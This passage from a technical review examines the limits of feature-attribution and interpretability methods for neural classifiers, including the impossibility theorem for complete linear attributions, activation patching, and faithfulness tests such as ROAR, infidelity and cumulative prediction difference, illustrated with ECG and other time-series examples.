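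$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every term changes this by $\nabla g - \sum_j p_j \nabla g$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. This cancellation is a good reason to explain probabilities, as Turbé and colleagues do, instead of the raw scores that Simonyan and colleagues preferred.

Srinivas and Fleuret answer that gradients of the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the chosen class, are also fragile. Adding a small, fast ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the slope by as much as 10. The gradient is especially vulnerable when the network is confident, because the true slope is then close to zero. However, the ripple does change the model slightly,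 and it has much less effect on methods that average over a path. Integrated gradients adds up the slope between baseline and input, so the ripple changes the total by at most $2\epsilon$.

None of this shows that ordinary training produces a misleading $g$. Gradient maps of trained networks often look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this is because the raw scores also act as a rough model of the data, with high scores for inputs typical of the class. They trained versions of one image network whose scores modelled the data more or less closely, and the gradients of the closer-fitting version were better at finding pixels that could be removed without harming accuracy.

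In one comparison, the gradients of the better-fitting version identified the unimportant pixels of an ordinary network more successfully than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This should worry anyone who uses gradient maps to study a particular network, because a map that works better when it comes from a different network probably describes the data at least as much as the network.

### Three models with an attribution of 1

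Switching to probabilities does not avoid a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). The result applies to every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whatever score the method explains.

As an example, let $x$ be a model's only feature, the strength of a pattern, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. All three models below score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each.

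| Model | Attribution | Slope at the input | Score at $x = 0.9$ | Score at $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| $2x - x^2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 | 1.08 | 0.88 |

Someone who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether a stronger pattern would raise the score, hardly change it or lower it.

Two models can also behave identically near an input and get different attributions. A model that equals $x$ above 0.5 and $9x - 4$ below it behaves exactly like the first model near the input, but its score at the baseline is −4, so its attribution is 5. The attribution depends on what the model does far from the recording the user is asking about.

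### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues allow the baseline to be a distribution $\mu$ as well as a single reference input, so completeness becomes

$$\sum_j \phi_j = s(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, s(X)$$

Linearity means that if the score is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The user wants to know how the score responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its actual value. For example, a cardiologist might ask whether a slightly taller peak would raise the score for a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is one kind of response, such as a rising score, and the alternative is another, such as a falling score. The user sees the attributions $\phi$ and can use any rule to decide between them, where $h(\phi)$ is the probability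 of rejecting the null hypothesis.

Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the set of models that fit the null hypothesis and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set that fit the alternative. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model:

$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{s \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(s))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{s \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(s))$$

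The theorem rests on two assumptions. One is that the feature can take values on both sides of the neighbourhood, and that the baseline has some weight outside it. A baseline of zeros normally lies well outside. The other is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that show the response in question near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The conclusion is then

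$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

Rejecting at random with probability $\tau$, without looking at the map, gives a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. This meets this limit exactly, so in the worst case no way of reading the map does better than random guessing.

The proof starts with any response near the input and any attribution $\phi$. We can build a model that depends only on feature $j$, follows the chosen response inside the neighbourhood, and takes values outside it that make its average over the baseline equal $s(x) - \phi$. By linearity and completeness, every method in the class must give feature $j$ the attribution $\phi$. We can build two such models with the same $\phi$, one that fits the null hypothesis and one that fits the alternative. All other features get zero in both, so the user sees identical maps and rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability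 $h$. Specificity is then at most $1 - h$ and sensitivity at most $h$, so they sum to at most 1.

### Experiments with retrained networks

A theorem about all possible networks might have little bearing on those that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per network.

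They varied each tested feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, holding the others fixed, and recorded the output. This gave the true answers for two tasks. The recourse task, named after decisions a person may want to reverse, such as loan refusals, was to determine whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, as it might be to a hospital's watermark on an X-ray.

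SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, probably because both tasks concern small changes and these methods use only the model's behavior near the input. All the methods were close to guessing on images. None of the datasets were time series, but the image tests treated each pixel as a feature, which is the nearest equivalent to scoring single time steps.

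Some of the failure on the recourse task comes from how the researchers read the attributions. They predicted that raising a feature would help if its attribution was above a threshold. But for a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients multiply the slope by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline or average. A feature below the baseline can therefore get a negative attribution even when raising it would raise the score. The researchers had centred the tabular features on zero, so with a baseline of zero, the attribution's sign would be a poor guide to which way to move a feature, even for a linear model. Dividing the attribution by the difference would recover the slope.

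The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation. The method generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, and no value in the data lies below that minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues cite other work that reads attributions in the same way, so the experiment is a reasonable test of common practice, but it is weaker evidence about what a more careful reader could learn. The theorem still holds because it covers any rule for reading the map.

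### How far the theorem reaches

Sensitivity and specificity in the theorem are minimums over every allowed model, and networks trained on heartbeats are a tiny part of that class. A defender of SHAP can argue that the problematic models will rarely occur in practice. The proof still works if the models' steepness is limited, but such a limit is a very weak description of a trained network.

Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result. They consider models of the form $ax^n - x$, draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and ask how often the attribution at $x = 1$ has a different sign from the slope. For $n = 2$ and a baseline distribution with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the attribution is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

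According to their proposition, the error rate is between 25% and 50% for every baseline whose average of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1. That seems too broad, because a baseline fixed at 0.8 meets the condition when $n = 2$, but the signs differ for only about 2% of the models. The average-case result shows that errors can be common in very simple models and that their frequency depends heavily on the baseline.

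Moving the baseline close to the input can avoid the theorem. With a baseline of 0.9, the three models in the table get attributions of 0.10, 0.01 and −0.08, which distinguish them. But the attributions then compare the input with a slightly weaker version of itself instead of with a normal recording.

Someone who thinks each fully specified question has one correct attribution can accept all of this. An attribution of 1 correctly answers "How much did the score rise between the baseline and the input?", but it misleads a reader who uses it to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. The model $x - x^2$ shows why that inference can fail. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, its attribution is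 zero, but its slope at the input is −1.

Gradients can show how a model behaves very close to an input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient perfectly separates models whose score barely changes from models whose score changes at least twice as much. This disproves the strongest claim, that no attribution method can reveal anything about a model's behaviour. Under the theorem's assumptions, however, no complete and linear method can reliably separate these models.

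But the neighbourhood may be too small to be useful. A cardiologist is more likely to ask what would happen if a wave were missing than if one voltage were a millionth higher. For some classifiers, even a correct gradient is uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* gives the example of piecewise constant functions, such as decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, whatever the tree has learned. The paper uses such cases to distinguish faithfulness from informativeness, since an explanation can be accurate and still add nothing to the prediction.

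### Asking the model a stated question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. For instance, to test whether a score is sensitive to one feature, one can draw $n$ random values of that feature within a range of width $\delta$ and call the model sensitive if any of them changes the score.

The number of runs depends on how abruptly the score can change. If its slope is never more than $L$, a change of size $\varepsilon$ cannot appear and vanish at a single point, and must be visible over a stretch about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide. The test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is

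$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so there is a 92% chance that at least one of five runs reveals it.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must be changed together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to detect more than 90% of real effects. At the same rate, 20 features would take about 200 million runs, and a search over all 360 steps of an ECG would be infeasible.

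A narrower question takes far fewer model runs to answer. In the two-window model, four runs give the score with both patterns, with each pattern alone and with neither. These scores show that either pattern is enough, and they distinguish the maximum from the linear score that had the same Shapley values. For an ECG, one could test whether the label stays the same without the P-wave, which takes one run for each way of removing the wave.

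Choosing how to remove part of a signal brings back some of the trouble with baselines. A flat line in place of a P-wave may be realistic, but many other edits produce signals unlike anything in the training data. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue that such signals make explanations less faithful. Their method breaks a recording into learned components, changes one, and rebuilds a complete series that is meant to stay close to real data. It needs only the classifier's outputs. However, running the classifier on an unrealistic signal still shows what it does with that signal.

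Occlusion queries the model directly, since each number in an occlusion map measures how the model's output changes when one stretch of the signal is replaced. Occlusion is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. An occlusion map therefore establishes some facts about a model's behaviour, as long as the reader knows which stretches were replaced and with what. It does not establish what happens when two stretches change together, which matters when they carry redundant evidence.

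### Whether a network's internals settle the matter

All of these methods compare inputs with outputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies a network's internal activations to look for the algorithm it runs. This might leave only one explanation, because two networks with identical outputs can still differ inside.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this hope on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained their main example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A classifier deciding whether two trends in a recording differ faces the same problem. A network could compute exclusive or as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", so it makes sense to ask which algorithm the network uses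 and where in the network it is carried out.

They searched in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they ran every sub-network, or circuit, by itself and kept those that gave the right answer every time. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit.
- Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those activations with others and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

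Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

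These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a working circuit with one harmless extra neuron counts as a second circuit. Two circuits that each give the right answer alone may also both be real, just as the early and late patterns are each sufficient in the two-window model. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because the method was meant to identify which algorithm the network runs.

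Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network it leaves out. They also take seriously the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the model. That is reasonable for an engineer repairing a fault, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether a diagnosis came from the heartbeat or from electrical noise. The networks were tiny, and the results may not carry over to large ones. But the number of explanations rose with network size over the range they could search, so anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks bears the burden of proof.

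### Activation patching in time-series transformers

Researchers cannot search large networks exhaustively, so they intervene on selected parts, usually by activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes.

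In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that identifies which of nine speakers pronounced a Japanese vowel. The network was 97.6% accurate and had three layers of eight attention heads, which pass information between time steps. The researchers took a recording that the network misclassified, giving the true speaker a probability of only 0.11, and copied in activations from another recording of the same speaker, which the network recognised with near certainty.

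Copying all the first-layer heads raised the true speaker's probability by 0.89. Copying just one head was nearly as effective, and any one of five heads in that layer brought the probability above 0.78. The question of which head holds the missing evidence therefore has at least five answers. By contrast, copying the output of one of these heads one time step at a time gave increases that added up to only 0.43, compared with 0.68 for the whole head.

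The effects of combining patches were also unpredictable. The researchers ranked single patches, each covering one head at one time step, and applied them cumulatively. Five patches brought the probability to 0.54, adding the sixth lowered it to 0.48, and ten brought it to 0.74. A ranking of individual patches has the same weakness as a saliency map, because it assigns one number to each part even though that part's effect depends on the others.

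The redundancy among heads may be specific to that recording. In the only other pair the researchers tested, the first layer again had a large effect (0.67), but the best single head raised the probability by only 0.19. They patched attention heads but not the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each time step separately.

### Reliance, necessity and construction

Different interventions can also point to different components. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, studied forecasting models on eight datasets. One of the models was PatchTST, which cuts a series into short patches, mixes information between them with attention, and processes each one with a feed-forward network.

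Removing attention from the trained PatchTST raised its average forecasting error by 14.4%. A new model trained without attention had an error only 2.0% higher than the original's. The original model relied on attention, but a model of this kind can do almost as well without it. Saying only that "attention matters" or "attention does not matter" would therefore be misleading. The retrained model is a different network, so its success does not show that the original ignored attention.

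Kim and Kim also tested where a simple linear model becomes able to predict properties such as a patch's variance from the activations. On average, the feed-forward part of the first layer improved the linear model's accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and attention improved it by 6.4. With attention removed, the feed-forward part improved it by 27.4 points, slightly more than the two combined. On one dataset, attention had added only 0.2 points, but removing it still raised the forecasting error by 11.4%, so the linear model's accuracy did not reflect everything the forecasts depended on.

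Activation patching is biased toward the feed-forward part here. The feed-forward part computes its output from what it receives from attention, so restoring that saved output also restores some of attention's contribution. Kim and Kim therefore do not treat a larger effect for the feed-forward part as evidence that it matters more.

### What patching one component at a time misses

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which interactions are invisible when researchers patch one component at a time. Suppose component A feeds component B, and summarise their outputs by the numbers $a$ and $b$. In the ordinary run both are 0, and B simply copies A, so $b = a$. Consider two hypotheses about the model's output:

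$$Y_1 = a + b, \qquad Y_2 = a + b + a(b - a)$$

If we patch A to 1, B recomputes to 1 as well, and both hypotheses predict an output of 2. If we patch B to 1 and leave A at 0, both predict 1. The extra term $a(b - a)$ is zero in both cases, as it would be for any other patch to A alone or B alone. But if we set A to 1 and hold B at 0, the first hypothesis predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

The number of such blind spots grows with the number of components. A cubic function of two outputs has 10 independent terms. When each component passes its output on linearly, single patches can determine only 7 combinations of these terms, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five components, there are 56 terms, and 40 combinations (71.4%) are undetermined. Other connections leave fewer blind spots. With the normalisation steps that Kadu and colleagues analyse, only terms of degree five or higher can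 be invisible, and with a simple softmax connection, no polynomial term can be.

Those results describe idealised connections. In 185 runs on three language models, every cubic interaction had some effect on the results of single patches, though often very little. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that the connection predicted had a mean-square effect more than ten times as large when the researchers patched both components at once as when they patched only one.

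The remedy is to measure the missing combinations. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output with A set to $u$ and B to $v$, and let 0 stand for a component's ordinary output. The contrast

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

is zero when B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the example with $u = v = 1$, it is 0 under the first hypothesis and $2 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 1$ under the second.

Kadu and colleagues measured this contrast in a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. The circuit completes a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. The contrast was small, at 2.62% of the later head's typical effect in the median run, although it could be much larger for single combinations. A preregistered repeat with 24 new prompts also met both of its criteria for a small effect. The comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most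 of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

A model fitted only to the single patches had a typical error of 7.45 units of raw score in predicting the contrast, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero. The joint patches were needed to show that the effects nearly added up.

There is little reason to expect equally small contrasts in the vowel classifier, where patching one head could produce most of the effect of patching a whole layer, and a sixth patch reversed part of the effect of the first five. A researcher would have to patch two heads together before using the effect of one to predict what happens when the other changes. For each pair of replacement values, computing the contrast takes only two runs beyond the usual single patches.

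## How the faithfulness of an explanation is tested

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model behaves on a particular input. Most tests of faithfulness alter the features that an explanation ranks high or low and measure how the class score changes. Unlike planted-feature benchmarks, which compare the explanation with the data, these tests compare it with the model. They differ in how the explanation is interpreted and how the recording is altered.

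### Removing time steps in order of relevance

A perturbation test ranks the time steps by attribution, replaces them one after another with a supposedly neutral value such as zero, and records the probability of the original class after each replacement. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly when the most relevant steps go first and hardly change when the least relevant go first. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, measure the gap between the two curves with the degradation score:

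$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{least}} - q_i^{\text{most}}\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of replacements, and $q_i$ is the probability of the original class after $i$ replacements, computed separately for each of the two orders. The score lies between −1 and 1 and is zero if the order makes no difference. Some replacement values lower the probability wherever they are inserted, and taking the difference between the two orders cancels much of this effect.

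A correct ranking can get a low degradation score when the evidence is redundant. In the two-window model with the input (1, 0.9), removing the early pattern and then the late one gives class scores of 0.9 and 0, while the opposite order gives 1 and 0. A map that correctly ranks the early window first therefore scores only (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05. If the model used the early window alone, the same ranking would still be correct but would score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. So the score can compare two maps of one model, but it is a poor way to compare maps of different models.

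The test also ignores the size of the attributions. The gradient and the Shapley values both rank the early window first, so both get 0.05, although the gradient gives the late window nothing and the Shapley values give it 0.45. Turbé and colleagues examined size separately by plotting the drop in score against the share of positive attribution they had removed. None of the six methods they tested followed the line they had derived for correctly weighted attributions. A time step with 10% of the attribution doesn't necessarily account for 10% of the score, and they conclude that the attributions work more like a ranking. One possible reason can be seen in the two-window model, where the early pattern has a Shapley value of 0.55 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.1.

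Researchers usually average the results over many inputs, which can hide failures on single ones. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested maps for 30 series drawn at random from a panel of 174,685. On average, restoring positions in order of attribution recovered the forecast far faster than restoring them in random order, a statistically significant difference, but individual series departed substantially from the average. This is good evidence for the method across that panel, but a doctor examining one heartbeat would still have to test the map for that heartbeat.

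### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Other tests grade a set of features instead of a ranking. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two measures that Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed for text classifiers in 2020. Let $x^R$ be the input with only the features in the set $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with those features removed:

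$$\text{Suff}(R) = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{Comp}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A low sufficiency value is good, because it means that the chosen features alone keep the score high. A high comprehensiveness value is good, because it means that the score falls without them. For the input (1, 0.9), with zeros for removed windows, the values are:

| Set | Score with only this set | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this set | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
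|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| {b} | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The late window guarantees the label, but its comprehensiveness is zero, the same as for a stretch of signal the model ignores. Sufficiency tests whether some features are enough for the prediction, while comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them. When the evidence is redundant, features can be enough for the prediction even though it doesn't depend on them.

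Shanklin and colleagues note that people who offer an explanation usually don't specify which claim they are making. They sort eight criteria by the claim each one tests: that attributions predict changes in the score, that disturbing the chosen features moves the score, or that the chosen features support the score without the rest. Someone who explains a prediction with a sufficient input subset is making the third claim, so it would be unfair to penalize that subset for low comprehensiveness.

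Another weakness is that neither measure penalises unnecessary features. The set {a, b} has the best value on both, and a set that contains the entire recording always has a sufficiency of zero. Researchers therefore usually compare sets of the same size, such as the $k$ features with the highest attributions. Sufficiency is negative when the chosen features give a higher score than the complete recording. Since lower is better, an explanation gets a better value for leaving out evidence against the class, such as the complaint about the taste in Camburu's beer review.

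### Infidelity

Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues take from 2019 work by Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues, tests the numbers themselves. It treats the attributions as coefficients that should predict how far the score falls when something is subtracted from the input. If $I$ is the amount subtracted from each feature, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester chooses, then

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

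Lower values are better. For the two-window model, we assume the test removes the early pattern, the late pattern or both, each with probability one third. The gradient gives the coefficients (1, 0). The Shapley and occlusion values have to be divided by the amounts removed, 1 and 0.9, which gives (0.55, 0.5) for Shapley and (0.1, 0) for occlusion.

| Removed | Actual drop | Predicted by (1, 0) | Predicted by (0.55, 0.5) | Predicted by (0.1, 0) |
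|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pattern | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Late pattern | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Infidelity** | | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.27 |

The Shapley coefficients have the lowest infidelity of the three, although they mispredict the effect of removing either pattern alone. No coefficients give zero infidelity, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce a maximum. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.09, with coefficients of 0.4 and 1/3. These predict a drop of only about 0.7 when both patterns are removed, so the explanation with the lowest infidelity doesn't satisfy completeness.

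Which method scores best depends largely on what the test removes. If the test removes one pattern at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of zero, lower than the gradient and the Shapley values. If it always removes both patterns together, the gradient and the Shapley values have an infidelity of zero and occlusion has 0.81. If it subtracts tiny amounts from each window, the gradient is almost exactly right. An infidelity value therefore means little unless the researcher also reports what the test subtracted and why a user would care about those changes.

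### Contributions that cancel

Removing several features at once can hide large effects that point in opposite directions. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this has distorted the evaluation of time-series explanations. Suppose the probability of "faulty" is

$$0.5 + 0.3u - 0.3v + 0.05w + 0.05z$$

and all four features equal 1, so the probability is 0.6. One map ranks $u$ and $v$ first, which is correct. Setting both to zero leaves the probability at 0.6. Another map ranks $w$ and $z$ first, and removing those lowers it to 0.5. A test that removes the top two features together would prefer the second map, which missed the two strongest influences.

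Jang and colleagues propose removing the features one at a time and adding up the changes. Let $p(x)$ be the list of class probabilities, and $x_k$ the input after removing the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions. The cumulative prediction difference is

$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert p(x_k) - p(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1$$

where the norm adds the absolute changes over all classes. In the example, removing $u$ and then $v$ takes the probability of "faulty" from 0.6 to 0.3 and back. With two classes each change counts twice, so the total is 1.2, compared with 0.2 for $w$ and $z$. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), is the same sum with the least important features removed first, and there lower is better.

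Jang and colleagues applied both kinds of test to a network that predicts deaths in hospital from patient records. Their own method, TIMING, is a version of integrated gradients that holds random segments of the series at their actual values. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn which cells to mask.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing the top 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 removals (higher is better) |
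|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed value | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

The two rows for integrated gradients are the best evidence for the argument because they use the same attributions and differ only in the ranking rule. Ranking by signed value removes evidence for the class first, so the effects add up and more predictions change. Ranking by absolute value mixes evidence for and against the class, and few predictions change even though the individual steps move the probabilities further.

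Still, cancellation is part of how the model behaves. Removing several stretches of signal together correctly shows whether the model would keep its label without them. The new measure instead tracks how much each removal changes the output. It adds no information when every removal lowers the score. In the two-window model, the changes in the class score add up to 1 whichever pattern is removed first, so the total after both removals is the same for a good ranking and a bad one.

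Jang and colleagues warn that a method could inflate its CPD by alternating between positive and negative attributions. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so a removal order that alternately raises and lowers them keeps them in the range where each removal has a large effect. They sensibly ask researchers not to use the signs this way, but the measure then relies on the people who design the methods to comply.

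### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these tests run the network on damaged recordings, and the damage itself may change the prediction. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, an image network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks they trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class was evidently still there, but the first network had never learned to classify such images.

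In a time series, the replacement value may also resemble one of the classes, as a flat line resembles a stopped heart. Baer and colleagues explain that replacing important steps with such a value can strengthen the prediction of that class, even when the saliency map is good. They suggest this could help explain why, for most datasets in an earlier benchmark of 16 replacement strategies, no strategy changed the predicted label of more than 60% of recordings.

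### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has three steps:

1. Compute a map for every input in the training and test sets.
2. In each input, replace the fraction $t$ of features with the highest attributions by a constant.
3. Train new networks from random starting weights on the altered training set, and measure their accuracy on the altered test set.

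A good attribution method should lower accuracy more than a random ranking does. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each value of $t$, on three sets of photographs. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network) did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine maps from noisy copies of the input did much better.

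ROAR retrains networks on the altered inputs, which makes those inputs familiar. But it then measures how well a new network can learn the task without the features the map marks, rather than which features the original network used. Suppose an early and a late pattern always occur together, and the original network uses only the early one. A correct map marks the early window. When that window is removed, the new networks learn to use the late one and their accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct map scores no better than a map that marks noise.

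Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy. They propose measuring accuracy at several values of $t$ to find where it suddenly falls. This would reveal a group of redundant features, but not which of them the original network relied on. Turbé and colleagues raise much the same objection and say that ROAR describes properties of the dataset.

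The experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until 75% of the features were gone. Hooker and colleagues treat the quick fall as a false signal. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and least-squares fitting generally gives weight to uninformative features that help subtract such noise from the others. The original model very probably did rely on those 12 features, so the test without retraining reflected how the model worked, while ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model could predict the label equally well without them.

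ROAR also favours smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the benchmark. Blurring does not use the network, so it cannot add information about the network. But it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result under ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81. Taking the maximum over neighbouring pixels instead had a similar effect.

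The blurring result alone is not decisive, because smoothing a noisy map can make the information it already contains easier to use. Song and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on bird photographs, without using any explanations. When they removed half of each picture as scattered random pixels, retrained networks were 71% accurate, compared with 28% when they removed half as a single random rectangle. Neither pattern depends on the network, but the rectangle scores far better as an explanation. An ECG should behave the same way because neighbouring samples are nearly equal, so the shape of a heartbeat stays readable after deleting every second sample but not after deleting half a second of signal.

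They also give a small example in which a useless map scores better under ROAR than a faithful one. The data have two independent features, and the label is a copy of the first. A map that always marks the first feature, whatever the model, gets the best possible result, because the remaining feature does not predict the label. A faithful map of a model that mistakenly uses the second feature gets the worst result, because removing that feature does not reduce a new network's accuracy, even though this map would be the valuable one for a developer looking for a fault.

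### Training the network with gaps

Turbé and colleagues test the original network but change how they train it. During training, they replace random blocks of each batch of recordings with noise from a standard normal distribution, which matches the scale of their normalised signals. Each block is 1 to 7 steps long, and together the blocks cover up to 80% of the series. The test replaces time steps with the same kind of noise, so the network has already been trained on such noise.

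If $\bar{x}$ is the altered recording, the test records the relative drop in the class probability:

$$\tilde{S}(\bar{x}) = \frac{s(x) - s(\bar{x})}{s(x)}$$

Plotting this against the fraction of time steps replaced gives one curve for the most relevant steps and another for the least relevant. Let $A_{\text{top}}$ and $A_{\text{bottom}}$ be the areas under them. A good map has a large $A_{\text{top}}$ and a small $A_{\text{bottom}}$, which a second measure combines:

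$$F = \frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}} + (1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}$$

Only steps with positive attributions enter the ranking, which largely avoids the cancellation that Jang and colleagues describe but ignores evidence against the class.

Turbé and colleagues published four conflicting maps of one heartbeat, and these measures can be used to compare the methods that produced them. For the Transformer on the ECG data, Shapley sampling had an $A_{\text{top}}$ of 0.619, DeepLiftShap 0.539 and DeepLift 0.441. KernelShap had 0.150, slightly below the 0.156 of a random ranking. So at least one of the four methods was uninformative in this setting, which leaves the disagreement among the other three to be explained. Shapley sampling had the largest $A_{\text{top}}$ for every combination of network and dataset except one, though in one of those cases it tied with GradShap.

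The method cannot test a classifier already trained in the ordinary way. A network trained on signals with missing blocks may also rely on more of the signal, so its maps may not resemble those of an ordinary network. The training and test distributions also match less closely than Turbé and colleagues suggest when they call them identical. Training places the gaps at random, while the test places them on the steps that a map marks as most relevant. A recording that is missing all of its strongest evidence and nothing else must be rare in training.

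### Replacement values from the data

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods*, wanted a test that works on classifiers as they are. They repeated Turbé and colleagues' test on similar synthetic data, with four classifiers that had not been trained on gaps. As the noise increased, all four came to predict the same class for every recording. The attribution methods scored almost the same, and their ranking did not match the original results. Because the classifiers had not been trained on gaps, this is weak evidence against the original test, but it does show that the noise works badly without that training.

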